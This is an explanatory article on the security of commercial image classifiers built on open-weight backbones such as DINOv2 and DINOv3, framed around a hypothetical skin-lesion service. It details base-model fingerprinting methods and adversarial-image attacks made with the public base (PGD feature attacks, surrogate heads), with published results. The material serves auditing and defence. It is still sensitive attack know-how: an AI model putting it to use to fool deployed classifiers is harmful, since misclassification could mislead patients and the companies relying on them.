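# Security of commercial vision systems built on open-source model weights

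## How vision products are built on open weights

A commercial vision system takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as which product is on a shelf, whether a weld is cracked, or what kind of mole a photograph shows. It does this with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A company can find good values for the weights by training a network from scratch on its own images, or it can download a network whose trained weights someone else has published and adapt it. The downloaded network is called the base model, or backbone, and adapting it with private images is called fine-tuning.

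Fine-tuning an open model costs far less than training one from scratch, but it also lets an attacker download a large part of the product before ever querying it. How much that helps the attacker depends on how much the company changed the public weights, what the service lets users see, and what the attacker wants.

### The base model and the head

A hypothetical company runs a service that sorts photographs of skin into ten classes, including melanoma, ordinary mole and eczema. The company has 5,000 labelled patient images, 500 per class. It starts from a public network with about 86 million parameters that turns any image into 768 numbers. Networks of this size are easy to obtain. For example, the ViT-B model in DINOv3, a family of image networks from Meta, has 86 million parameters (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026, *DINOv3*).

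When a photograph arrives, the software resizes it, often to 224 by 224 pixels, and rescales its colour values as the base model requires. The base model is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches. Microsoft's *facebook-dinov2-base-imagenet1k-1-layer*, a catalogue page for a model from DINOv3's predecessor DINOv2, describes the steps. A linear map turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the network adds information about the patch's position and puts one extra list at the front to represent the whole image. With patches 14 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image has 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer every list takes in information from the others. The final list for the whole image is its features, written f(x) for an image x.

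Nothing in f(x) is a diagnosis. Meta trained these networks on unlabelled images, so the 768 numbers amount to a general description of what the picture looks like, with no slot for melanoma. Getting from the description to an answer is the job of the head, h. The simplest head is one linear layer. It multiplies the features by a table of weights W with ten rows and 768 columns, adds ten further numbers b, and so obtains one score per class:

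$$z = W f(x) + b$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

The service answers with the class that has the largest probability. The product model as a whole is h(f(x)).

The table W holds 768 × 10 = 7,680 numbers and b holds 10, for a total of 7,690. If the company leaves the base model unchanged, these numbers are the only private part of the deployed model. At four bytes per number, they take up about 31 kilobytes. The public part, which anyone can download, takes up about 344 megabytes, roughly 11,000 times as much.

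### Why companies do not train their own

Siméoni and colleagues report that one pre-training run of the largest DINOv3 model, with 7 billion parameters, took 61,440 hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips, equivalent to seven years on a single chip. They roughly estimate that the whole project took 9 million hours, nearly 150 times as much. DINOv2 took less, at 22,016 hours on the older A100. The smaller DINOv3 models are made by distillation, in which a small network learns from the large one, so even the 86-million-parameter version depends on the large model's training run.

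Training a model like DINOv3 from scratch also takes a lot of data. Meta's release announcement, *DINOv3* (2025), reports 1.7 billion training images, 340,000 times as many as the skin company owns. Roboflow's *DINOv3 Guide* (2026), from a firm that sells tools for building vision systems, identifies the obstacle as the huge annotated dataset that most engineering teams lack. That is not quite right for DINOv3, which needed no annotations; the computing and the number of images are harder to obtain. Either obstacle gives companies a commercial reason to build on open weights instead.

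Reusing open weights would make little sense if general-purpose features worked badly on specialised images. Siméoni and colleagues tested this on satellite images, keeping the base model frozen and training only the components added on top. Across six satellite classification tasks, their largest model, trained on ordinary web images, averaged 81.6, against 79.9 for the better of two models built for earth observation. The developers ran this comparison on their own model, and the result may not hold for skin photographs. It does explain why a company might leave the public weights unchanged, which matters a good deal for security.

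### Evidence that commercial systems do this

Meta (2023) presented DINOv2 as a backbone that needs no fine-tuning, and in August 2025 it released DINOv3 under a licence that permits commercial use. Meta names two users, neither of which is a company. The World Resources Institute monitors deforestation with DINOv3, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses DINOv2 in building robots to explore Mars.

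Most of the companies visible in public sources are suppliers. Roboflow invites its customers to train and deploy DINOv3 on its platform, and its catalogue page, Roboflow's *DINOv2*, describes the older model as free for commercial use. Lightly sells a workflow for fine-tuning and distilling DINOv3. NVIDIA trained its own backbone using the DINOv2 method and offers it, in NVIDIA's *TAO Commercial Pretrained NV-Dinov2 Model*, as a foundation for tasks with few labelled examples. These suppliers' descriptions of their own products show that a business can buy a ready-made way to turn public weights into a working product, but not how many have done so. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *SecurityNet* that many public models are already used in companies' products, but their example is the integration of Hugging Face models into Amazon SageMaker, which is also a platform for developers.

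Phone apps permit an actual count, because the model often ships inside the app. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 Android apps in image-related categories and found 267 models in TFLite, Google's format for running networks on phones. They set aside 182 identical models that came straight from a Google software framework. They compared the other 85 with the 91 models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public repository. Of the 85, 43 matched a public model in more than 80% of their layer structure. (That is 50.59%, the figure in the paper's results; its introduction gives 61.18%, so "half or somewhat more" is as precise as one should be.)

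A shared structure does not prove shared weights, since a developer can copy a design and train it from scratch. The researchers therefore also measured the longest run of consecutive layers with parameters identical to the public model's, as a share of all layers. Six of the 43 scored above 95%. Ten fine-tuned models chosen for closer study ranged from 29.79% to 98.46%. The highest score belonged to a skin-cancer classifier, a real counterpart to the hypothetical skin service, built by adding a classification layer to the end of MobileNetV2, a small public network from Google. One differing layer in 65 would give that score, so the developers seem to have changed almost nothing but the classification layer.

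The count is five years old, and more recent work repeats the claim without updating the number. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps and write in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* that apps commonly use TensorFlow Hub models to save on training. *THEMIS* (2025) lists fine-tuning such a model as an ordinary option for developers, along with training from scratch and using a public model unchanged. The proportion is unknown for services that run on a company's own servers, where outsiders cannot inspect the package.

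### How deep the fine-tuning goes

The spread from 29.79% to 98.46% reflects, at least in part, how much of the base model each such company chooses to alter.

In head-only tuning, the company trains h and leaves f unchanged. (When the head is a single linear layer, researchers call this linear probing.) Because the public weights stay the same, anyone who has the public network and prepares the image in the same way can compute exactly the same 768 features as the product. Training is quick because the company can run its 5,000 images through the base model once, store the results, and fit the head to them.

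Adapter tuning also freezes the public weights but trains small added parts inside the network. LoRA, the best-known method, leaves a weight matrix W₀ in place and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

$$W_0 + BA$$

Suppose W₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the correction takes only 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 numbers. AdaptFormer instead attaches a small side branch to each layer. Both methods leave the public weights unaltered, but the added parts change the features the network produces. With LoRA, a company may add BA into W₀ before deployment and store only the sum. The merged matrices then no longer match the download, although the rest still do.

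Full fine-tuning trains all 86 million weights along with the head, so any of them may change. The result is still a modified version of the public network, because training starts from the public weights and changes them in small steps. With 5,000 images, ten passes over the data in batches of 50 take only 1,000 steps, whereas Siméoni and colleagues trained their smaller models for 1.25 million. How far the weights move also depends on the step size, which the company chooses and rarely publishes.

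For the skin service the options look like this. The adapter row assumes LoRA as above, on two matrices in each of twelve layers.

| Depth | Public weights left identical | Numbers the company trains | Features equal to the public ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only tuning | All, about 86 million | 7,690 | Yes |
| Adapter tuning | All, unless merged | About 303,000 | No |
| Full fine-tuning | None for certain | About 86 million | No |

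The company trains 1.5 parameters per patient image in the top row and about 17,000 in the bottom row.

Products do not always fit the table neatly. A company can freeze the early layers and train the late ones, which *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) groups with LoRA as partial fine-tuning. According to the paper, full fine-tuning is usual for small models, and partial methods become more practical as models grow. A network of 86 million weights is small by current standards, so the skin company could use any of the three depths, and an outsider cannot assume which. Conversion for phones often includes quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save space, so even a frozen base may no longer match the public weights exactly. A test for exact equality, like the one in the 2021 app count, can therefore understate how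 much a product reuses.

### What the attacker holds

An attacker has white-box access when they have the product's weights, including those of its head. Yang and colleagues use the term more strictly, also requiring knowledge of the training data and method, but an attacker can compute everything the product computes from the weights alone. Putting the model in a phone app comes close to giving attackers this access. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a survey of security for models that run on phones, that an attacker can fully extract such a model by reverse engineering the app or copying the device's memory. Extraction can take little work. Wei and colleagues unpacked each app with a standard tool, searched two folders for files with the usual names, and kept whatever loaded as a model.

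If the skin service runs on the company's own servers, its users see only its answers. An attacker limited to this has black-box access, meaning they can only send photographs and study the answers.

Open weights make grey-box access possible, which falls between black-box and white-box access. The attacker has the product's answers and also the public base model, assuming they have worked out which one the company used. Against a head-only product, this is close to white-box access by weight count, because the attacker lacks only 7,690 of the 86 million weights. They can also compute the features of any photograph on their own machine, without sending the company a query. Against a fully fine-tuned product, the public weights only approximate the base inside the product. How good the approximation is has to be tested and differs from one attack to the next.

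Services differ in how much information they return per query. A service may return only a label, such as "melanoma", which conveys at most 3.3 bits if there are ten classes. It may instead return the probabilities for all ten classes, which amount to nine independent numbers because they sum to one, though many services round them or report only the top few. Or it may return the features, 768 numbers per query, for customers who want to build image search or their own classifier.

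Probabilities reveal more than labels. What features reveal depends on how the model was tuned. With head-only tuning, the features are the public model's own output, so they make the base model easy to recognise but expose nothing about the patients or the head. With full fine-tuning, the private images have influenced all 768 features.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker may try to fool the skin service by altering a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference but the product changes its answer. An attacker may also try to learn about the training data, either by finding out whether a particular patient's photograph was among the 5,000 or by recovering a likeness of it. A competitor may copy the service by collecting its answers and training a cheaper model to give the same ones. Finally, someone may exploit a behaviour that whoever published or tampered with the base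 model hid in the weights before the company downloaded them, and that the product then inherited.

These four goals match the usual divisions in the research literature, with some differences in emphasis. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) sort attacks by whether they run from data to model, model to data or model to model, and leave out altered images because others have surveyed them thoroughly.

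Zhang and colleagues reviewed well-known papers on copying models and on identifying training images, and found that in every one the researchers had trained their target model from scratch. These targets were often mediocre. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, they averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for public models that other people had trained to perform well. The attacks sometimes gave different results when Zhang and colleagues ran them on public models. A target trained from scratch also has no public base, so a success rate from such a paper cannot be assumed to apply to the skin service.

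Achieving one of these goals can also help an attacker achieve another. Wang and Luan point to earlier work in which a copied model was used to recover training data or to make images that fool the original. If a competitor copies the skin service to save money, anyone with access to the copy can test altered photographs on it repeatedly without the tests appearing in the company's logs.

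## Finding out whether an attacker can identify the base model

An attacker can't use the public base model until they know which one it is. Many vision networks are public, but a company with 5,000 images will probably start from a well-known one, so the attacker begins with a shortlist. Anyone assessing the skin service should gather evidence in the order an attacker would, starting with the easiest to get, which is what the company has published, and then testing how the service answers chosen images. A wrong guess can weaken the attack. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier studies that altered images transfer only to a limited degree between different architectures.

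### What the company discloses

Licence notices are a good place to start. Apache 2.0, a common open licence, requires anyone who redistributes the licensed software to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. A phone app that contains the base model redistributes it, so the app's screen of open-source licences may name the model. The requirement doesn't apply to a service that runs only on the company's servers, because the company isn't redistributing the model.

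On Hugging Face, a large public repository, the description pages that accompany published models, called model cards, have a field for the base model. The skin company may keep its final model private but have published an early version with that field filled in. A medical product may also have a validation paper, which will usually name the network in its methods section. A job advertisement that lists experience with DINOv2 is weaker evidence, because the team may use DINOv2 without having shipped a product built on it. Any of these clues can become outdated if the company changes its base model.

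The files inside an app or device can reveal its base model. Layer names and the sizes of the weight tables show the architecture, and the auditor can then compare the weights with those of each public download. The 2021 count of Android apps used this method. Because quantized weights stay close to the originals, the auditor should look for close matches as well as exact ones. Full fine-tuning makes the comparison harder. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) provides networks for testing methods that predict, from weights alone, whether one network was derived from another.

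Technical documentation can also help narrow the candidates. If the skin service's documentation mentions 768 features, that suggests a transformer of the ViT-B size, but many public models fit that description. If the service returns the features themselves, one photograph may be enough to identify the model. The auditor runs the photograph through each candidate and compares the resulting features with those from the service. If only the head was tuned, the correct candidate's features will match the service's up to rounding.

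### Teacher model fingerprinting

*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can identify the base model, which the paper calls the "teacher", even when the company has disclosed nothing and the service returns only a label. Under head-only tuning, the product's answer depends on an image x only through its features f(x). Two images with the same features must therefore get the same label, whatever the head is and whatever its classes mean. An attacker who can make two very different images with nearly the same features in one candidate base can test for that base by checking whether the product gives both images the same label.

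The attacker takes an ordinary photograph x and a candidate base f_j, and searches for a second image x′ that solves

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \lVert f_j(\tilde{x}) - f_j(x) \rVert_2$$

with every pixel value between 0 and 255. The search starts from plain grey. Chen and colleagues ran it for 30,000 small steps, each of which changed the pixels so as to bring the features closer together. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers spoils the match slightly, so they checked that the candidate network itself still gave both images the same label, and started again if it didn't. The finished x′ tends to look like an abstract noisy pattern.

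The attacker makes a set of such pairs for every candidate, sends both images of each pair to the product, and counts how often the product gives them the same label. The guess is the candidate with the highest share of matches. The attacker searches for the pairs entirely on their own machine, and can reuse them against any other product that might use the same base model.

Matching features at deep layers gives more distinctive pairs than matching them at early layers, which respond to edges and textures. When Chen and colleagues matched early layers, x′ resembled the original photograph, and unrelated networks also gave the pair the same label, which causes false matches.

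The candidates were seven convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled pictures: DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet18, VGG16, VGG19 and two copies of AlexNet trained by different providers. Each network was used to build 18 products, one for each combination of six datasets and three head designs, making 126 in all. The photographs came from a public collection unrelated to the products' training data. The following results are for products built with the base frozen.

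| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct base named | Also passed the stricter test described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 of 126 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 106 of 126 | 0 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 of 126 | 32 |
| 20 | 280 | 123 of 126 | 97 |
| 50 | 700 | 126 of 126 | 125 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 126 of 126 | 126 |

With 140 label-only queries, the attack identified the base model 95% of the time. These are early results on older networks, and the skin service uses a vision transformer, which is a different kind of model. But the argument about equal features doesn't depend on the kind of network, so a company that freezes its base model should assume the attack works until its own test shows otherwise.

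### How many matches count as evidence

A wrong candidate's pairs will sometimes match by luck. Suppose the skin service, when shown these odd images, gives each of its ten labels equally often and independently. Two images then get the same label with probability

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k^2 = 10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$$

If the attacker sends 10 pairs, the chance of at least 8 matches is

$$\sum_{m=8}^{10} \binom{10}{m} 0.1^m \, 0.9^{10-m} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-7}$$

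or about one in 2.7 million. With six wrong candidates on the list, the chance that any of them does so well is still only about one in 450,000. Eight matches in ten would be overwhelming evidence against luck.

That calculation depends heavily on the labels being equally frequent. If the service labels 70% of the unfamiliar images "ordinary mole" and spreads the other 30% evenly over the remaining nine classes, the chance of a match is 0.7² + 9 × 0.033², or about 0.5. A wrong candidate then reaches 8 matches in 10 about 5.5% of the time, and with six wrong candidates, the chance that at least one does so is more than one in four. The company's balanced training set of 500 images per class doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's images, such as a photograph of an aeroplane, don't belong to any of the ten skin conditions, and the service may still give most of them the same label.

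Chen and colleagues repeatedly found high match rates for the wrong candidates. On one handwritten-digit product built on VGG19, the pairs made for AlexNet matched 86% of the time. The same problem occurred on products with only two classes, dog and cat. Images of random noise worked badly as starting points because products often gave them all the same label. Using noise and 100 pairs per candidate, the researchers identified the correct base for only 82 of the 126 products.

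Their stricter test discards all matches on the most frequent matched label and requires at least seven on the others. Any label other than the product's most common one has a frequency of at most one half, so if the product labels images at random, seven matches on such labels have a probability of at most (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%. Every identification that passed was correct. But the bound is weaker evidence than it suggests, because it ignores how many pairs the attacker sent. A ten-class product that labelled images evenly at random would produce about ten matches in 100 pairs, and more than half the time at least seven of them would remain after the discard. To guard against this, the auditor also needs a separate rule that at least 30% of the pairs must match for a ten-class product.

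Without making extra queries, the auditor can also measure how often labels agree by chance for this product, by comparing each photograph's label with that of the artificial image from a different pair. Using public skin photographs instead of aeroplanes should also help by spreading the answers over more classes. When Chen and colleagues started from digit images to probe digit classifiers, they got more varied labels and identified every base model correctly with 100 pairs per candidate.

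### When the company retrains more layers

Once fine-tuning changes the base model, two images with equal features in the public network no longer have exactly equal features in the product. Chen and colleagues retrained the last one to five blocks (groups of neighbouring layers) of each network and found that accuracy generally fell as they retrained more blocks. AlexNet and ResNet18 have only five blocks, so retraining five was close to full fine-tuning.

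The decline was uneven, for two reasons that matter for the skin service. First, retraining the late layers made ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 much harder to tell apart from the other candidates, but affected the other models less. Chen and colleagues suspect batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network using averages that drift towards the new data during fine-tuning. Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes its averages afresh for each image, so they would not have this source of drift. Second, accuracy sometimes rose again when four or five blocks were retrained, because the researchers had cut the step size from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ to keep training stable, so each weight changed less even though more weights could change. Knowing that a company used "full fine-tuning" is therefore not enough to predict whether the attack works. The auditor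 should also ask for the step size or, better, run the test.

The tests did not include adapter tuning. Adapters change the features, so they would probably produce fewer matches than a frozen base, but how many fewer depends on how much training changed the adapter weights.

### Ordinary images and shared machines

A practical drawback of artificial images is that a service may notice them. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) concerns a related kind of query, crafted to check whether someone has tampered with a model. Detectors trained on queries from one of three gradient-based methods caught 95% to 100% of queries from the other two, and 46% to 68% of queries from two less similar methods. Chen's pairs also come from a gradient-based search, but that search wasn't among the five methods tested.

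*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) used unaltered photographs instead. It tested 35 ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 variants made from them by methods such as fine-tuning, rounding or deleting weights, and compressing the input images. If the attacker already holds an exact copy of every possible variant, they can check how each one labels each photograph. They then send the target model the photograph that should eliminate the most candidates, rule out those that disagree with its answer, and repeat. This identified the variant with at most five photographs.

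It is more realistic that the product is a variant the attacker has never seen. Maho and colleagues then reduced each answer to right or wrong and compared the product's record of mistakes, Z, with a candidate's record, Y:

$$D = 1 - \frac{I(Z;Y)}{\min(H(Z),\,H(Y))}$$

H measures how varied a record is, and the mutual information I measures how much one record reveals about the other. D is 0 when both models fail on exactly the same photographs and 1 when their mistakes are unrelated. Photographs that every model gets right are useless for telling models apart, so the best results came from those on which known models disagreed most. With 100 of these photographs, the method recognised 95.2% of a suspected model's variants and wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated models. Picking the right model from a list of 30 was harder, and the method was correct 81.3% of the time with 100 photographs and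 91.8% with 500. With more than about 300, it failed only by not naming a model, never by naming the wrong one.

All of these variants kept the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the result is hard to apply to the skin service. To compare mistakes, an attacker would have to train a ten-class skin head on every candidate using their own labelled photographs, and some of the mistakes would come from the head rather than the base. The method also needs a product that makes mistakes, and Maho and colleagues say it can't handle a classifier with almost perfect accuracy.

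An attacker who can run a program on the same machine as the product may be able to identify the base model without querying the product. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) showed that timing differences in shared memory reveal which operations a network performs and in what order. The researchers used this pattern to distinguish 13 convolutional architectures with an average accuracy of about 90%. They concluded that it can't reveal the weights, because the operations run the same way whatever the weights are. The risk to the skin service depends on whether the company shares its hardware with outsiders.

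### Newer provenance tests

Recent work is usually written for model owners who want to prove that a product was built from their network. If the base model's weights are public, anyone can run the same tests, including an attacker. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work even when the product has a new head, which breaks most older tests because they expect the original kind of answer. The method alters photographs in groups of ten so that all ten produce the same classes and similar internal features in the base model, but scattered answers in unrelated networks. A product that answers consistently within each group was probably built from the base model.

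Geng and colleagues tested this on models whose task had changed, for example from classifying whole pictures to outlining objects. Their measure is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, with 0.5 being chance. It exceeded 0.8 in all 18 comparisons and was at least 0.97 in 13 of them. This is good evidence that replacing the head doesn't hide the base. But the classes stayed the same across tasks, whereas the skin service has ten classes that its base wasn't trained on. When they also removed part of the backbone, the AUC fell as low as 0.735.

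*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that a fine-tuned language model's outputs often stay close to its parent's. Comparing outputs is harder with vision products because a skin classifier, for example, has no output labels in common with its public base.

If the service exposes features, an attacker can compare them with those of candidate base models, even after fine-tuning. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) measures whether images that have similar features in one network also have similar features in another, and corrects for chance resemblance. The score distinguished same-family pairs of networks from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.92. A high score can reflect a shared architecture or type of model as well as shared training, so it would narrow the shortlist for the skin service's base model but might not identify a single download.

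### When identification fails

If the base model isn't on the attacker's list of candidates, the attack can't identify it and may return a wrong match. Chen and colleagues built 18 products on GoogLeNet, which they left off the list, and the attack correctly returned no match for 13 of them. For the other five, it returned a model that the product wasn't built on. It also returned a false match for 5 of 36 products trained from scratch.

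Using only part of the base also helps to hide it. When Chen and colleagues dropped the last block of each base and didn't tell the attacker how much remained, the attack still succeeded on all 126 products, but it succeeded on only 83 when they dropped the last two blocks. The way a product prepares its input can also interfere with the attack. In a test on 21 products, randomly cropping each image and resizing it reduced correct identifications from 21 to 13.

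Heavily fine-tuned models are still hard to trace to their base model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) attributes existing methods' difficulty to changes in both the weights and the behaviour. Distillation changes the model more, because the new network inherits none of the old one's weights. Geng and colleagues' method did no better than guessing on distilled classifiers, with an AUC between 0.445 and 0.559 on three datasets.

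A product might also combine several bases, for instance by joining 768 features from one network to 768 from another. Chen's and Geng's experiments used one base per product. A pair of images made to match in the first network would still have different features in the second, so the match rate should be lower than in either set of experiments. An attacker who suspected the combination could search for images that match in both networks at once, which is harder but not obviously impossible.

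### The family and the exact weights

Identifying the architecture or family of the base model tells an attacker less than identifying the exact file the company downloaded. Even if the skin service froze its base, a different training run of the same architecture would give the attacker a list of features with the right length but the wrong values.

The attack distinguished Chen's two AlexNets, which came from separate training runs, but closely related networks were much harder to tell apart. In another experiment, the candidates included clean networks and versions of them that the researchers had fine-tuned to plant a hidden behaviour. The attack identified the right version for 19 of 27 products built on altered networks and 15 of 27 built on clean ones. Maho and colleagues also found closely related models harder to distinguish. Once they knew the family, they identified the type of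 modification 73.7% of the time with 500 photographs, or 82.5% when they compared the product with two reference variants of each type instead of one.

Because the skin company knows which base model it used, it can check whether the fingerprinting test gets the right answer. It can run the test against its own service, using a list of the true base and its nearest public relatives, including other releases and sizes of the same model. If only the true base stands out, an outsider with the same list could find the exact weights. If several relatives score alike, the outsider would learn the model family and have a few downloads left to try. The company should know which result it got before deciding whether hiding the base is worth the effort.

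## Testing whether images made with the public base fool the product

An attacker who has identified the skin service's base model can prepare an attack on their own machine. They take a photograph of a melanoma, change its pixels slightly until the public base computes very different features for it, and upload the result. If the product still relies on roughly the same features, it will probably misclassify the photograph. The attacker needs to query the product only once, to check whether the image worked.

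### The attack on features

The attacker first sets a limit, ε, on how far any colour value may move. Studies write it as a fraction of the full range, so at 8/255 no value changes by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

$$L(x, x') = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so L starts near 0 and grows as the features turn away from the original ones.

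The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step the attacker computes how L would respond to a small change in every pixel value, moves each value by a fixed amount α in whichever direction increases L, and trims the result:

$$x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x'_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)\big)$$

Proj cuts back any change larger than ε and keeps every pixel value within the valid range. The search starts from a copy of the photograph with a little random noise added. Without the noise, the copy's features would match the photograph's exactly, so the gradient would be zero and the search would have no direction to follow.

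The formula contains no head, no labels and no patient images. Attacks like this date from 2018, when researchers gave an altered image the features of some other image in a public "teacher" network, and so fooled "student" classifiers built on that network. With head-only tuning, where the product's features are the public ones, it's easy to see why this works. Suppose the service scores melanoma (class a) above ordinary mole (class b). If the attack shifts the features by d, the new gap between the two scores is

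$$z'_a - z'_b = (z_a - z_b) + (w_a - w_b)\cdot d$$

where w_a and w_b are the rows of W for the two classes. The answer changes as soon as this gap turns negative for any other class b.

The attacker doesn't know W, so they push the features as far as possible and count on enough of the shift falling in a direction the head responds to. With ten classes, only nine independent directions in the 768-dimensional feature space affect the answer. A shift in a random direction would typically have about 11% of its length in those nine (the square root of 9/768). The shifts that attacks find aren't random, but this estimate suggests that knowing even a little about the head should help a lot.

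After adapter tuning or full fine-tuning, write the product's features as f(x) + Δ(x), where Δ is whatever the tuning added. The attack then moves them by

$$d + \big[\Delta(x') - \Delta(x)\big]$$

Δ can be large and still offer no protection, because a change that affects both photographs equally cancels out. The fingerprinting attack described earlier needs two images to keep nearly equal features inside the product, while the evasion attack only needs their features to stay far apart. A product that fine-tuning has made hard to identify may therefore still be easy to fool.

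### Guessing how the company tuned its model

An attacker can tune their own copy of the base for a similar task and attack that copy instead of the base itself. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such a surrogate has to resemble the product. They tuned 352 models from 21 public base models that had been trained without human labels, using four datasets: two of small everyday pictures, one of pet breeds and one of flowers. For some models they trained only a head of one or three layers, and for others they trained every weight. They then tested each model on attack images made with the other models from the same base, for about 20,000 comparisons in total.

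The surrogate attack fell furthest short of a white-box attack when the surrogate and the target differed in how much of the network the researchers had trained. Using a different dataset mattered less, and the number of layers in the head hardly mattered. Surrogate attacks nearly matched white-box attacks on targets where the researchers had trained only the head. They did much worse on fully fine-tuned targets, where anything else the attacker knew made almost no difference.

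Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the products with the base alone, using the cosine loss above. They report that this worked better than nearly all the surrogates, however they had tuned the target. One plausible reason is that a surrogate trained for the wrong task steers the attack towards mistakes that the product doesn't make. They also trained two sets of products from one ResNet-50 base that differed only in batch size, and attacked each product with images made on its counterpart in the other set. On average this worked no better than using the base alone. Keeping its training recipe secret therefore does little to protect the skin company from an attacker who has the base.

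The claim that the base-only attack beats "strong" black-box methods is much weaker. The black-box method tested, Square, searches by querying the target, and the researchers gave it ten queries per image. The same paper puts the normal budget for such methods at 1,000 to 100,000 queries. The comparison therefore shows only that the base-only attack beats Square when Square is limited to ten queries per image.

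It's also hard to tell how large the other effects are. The main results are charted as average differences from a white-box attack, and the text refers to standard settings from earlier studies without giving the pixel limit. The success rate is the share of all altered test images that the target gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. Averaged by base model, this rate ran from 48% to 90% on the easier set of everyday pictures, but only from 25% to 50% on flowers. Surrogate attacks were weaker on the two specialised datasets, which is mildly encouraging for a skin classifier, though the averages mix well-matched surrogates with badly matched ones.

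### What a stand-in head adds

Musso and colleagues provide firmer numbers for frozen bases from a test on detectors of AI-generated images. They built the detectors by adding small two-class heads to three public networks, CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions), Swin (another vision transformer) and DINOv2. They compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge at a perturbation limit of 8/255, counting only images that the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

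| What the attacker used | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Base and one trained linear layer | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Base and a full surrogate head | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| The detector's own weights (white-box) | 100% | 100% | 62% |

For the full surrogate head, the attacker trains two small layers that place each image's features near one of two sentences, such as "this image is fake". The attack then pushes a picture away from the correct sentence and towards the wrong one. Against CLIP this doubled the success rate. The increase fits the arithmetic about directions, since a two-class linear head responds to only one direction in feature space and most of an undirected push goes in other directions. A ten-class head responds to nine, so less of the base-only attack's push may be wasted against the skin service.

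The surrogate head needed little data. With 100 real and 100 fake images from the detector's training set, the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time against CLIP. The success rate fell to 85% when the attacker trained on a different collection of images, and to 70% when the attacker also didn't know how the developers had varied their training images, such as by cropping or blurring them. For the skin service, 70% to 85% is the more relevant range, because the attacker would use public skin photographs instead of the company's own.

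DINOv2 is the closest of the three to the skin service's likely base, and it resisted attack best. Musso and colleagues attribute this to smoother features but didn't test this separately. The search may instead have been too short, since even the white-box attack had only 14 steps and failed on 38% of images. A longer search might have found more errors, so it would be risky to treat 56% as the most an attacker could achieve.

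### After adapters and full fine-tuning

In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested LoRA, AdaptFormer and full fine-tuning on networks of the skin service's size. Their method attacks features inside the base instead of only its final output. For each layer it attacks, it compares all 197 lists of 768 numbers from the altered photograph with those from the original, and adjusts the image to make their average cosine similarity as low as possible.

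The search starts with three large steps against the first layer and stops there if the average cosine falls below 0.25. Otherwise it attacks layers 4 to 12 together, picks the four layers whose features moved furthest, and starts again on those four with 20 smaller steps. Which layers were weakest depended on how the base model was trained. They were the early layers in MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures; the middle layers in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2 and DINOv3; and the last layers in AugReg, which was trained on labelled pictures.

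At a limit of 10/255, the average success rates over ten datasets were as follows.

| Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.44% | 95.78% | 95.15% |
| MAE | 94.77% | 95.57% | 94.90% |
| DINO | 88.13% | 94.32% | 95.90% |
| All three | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that adapter tuning leaves a product more exposed than full fine-tuning. The bottom row shows a difference of about two percentage points in that direction, but nearly all of it comes from DINO's results on two datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the attack succeeded 37.09% of the time after full fine-tuning, 78.00% after LoRA and 90.28% after AdaptFormer. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 74.82%, 90.31% and 90.93%, in the same order. DINO's averages on the other eight datasets were 96.2%, 96.9% and 97.2%, so the tuning method hardly mattered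 there.

With AugReg as the base, the order on the house numbers was reversed: 89.88% after full fine-tuning, 81.62% after LoRA and 76.88% after AdaptFormer. Full fine-tuning can therefore protect a product substantially, but it clearly did so for only one base, on one or two tasks. The developer could not have predicted from the tuning method alone where it would help.

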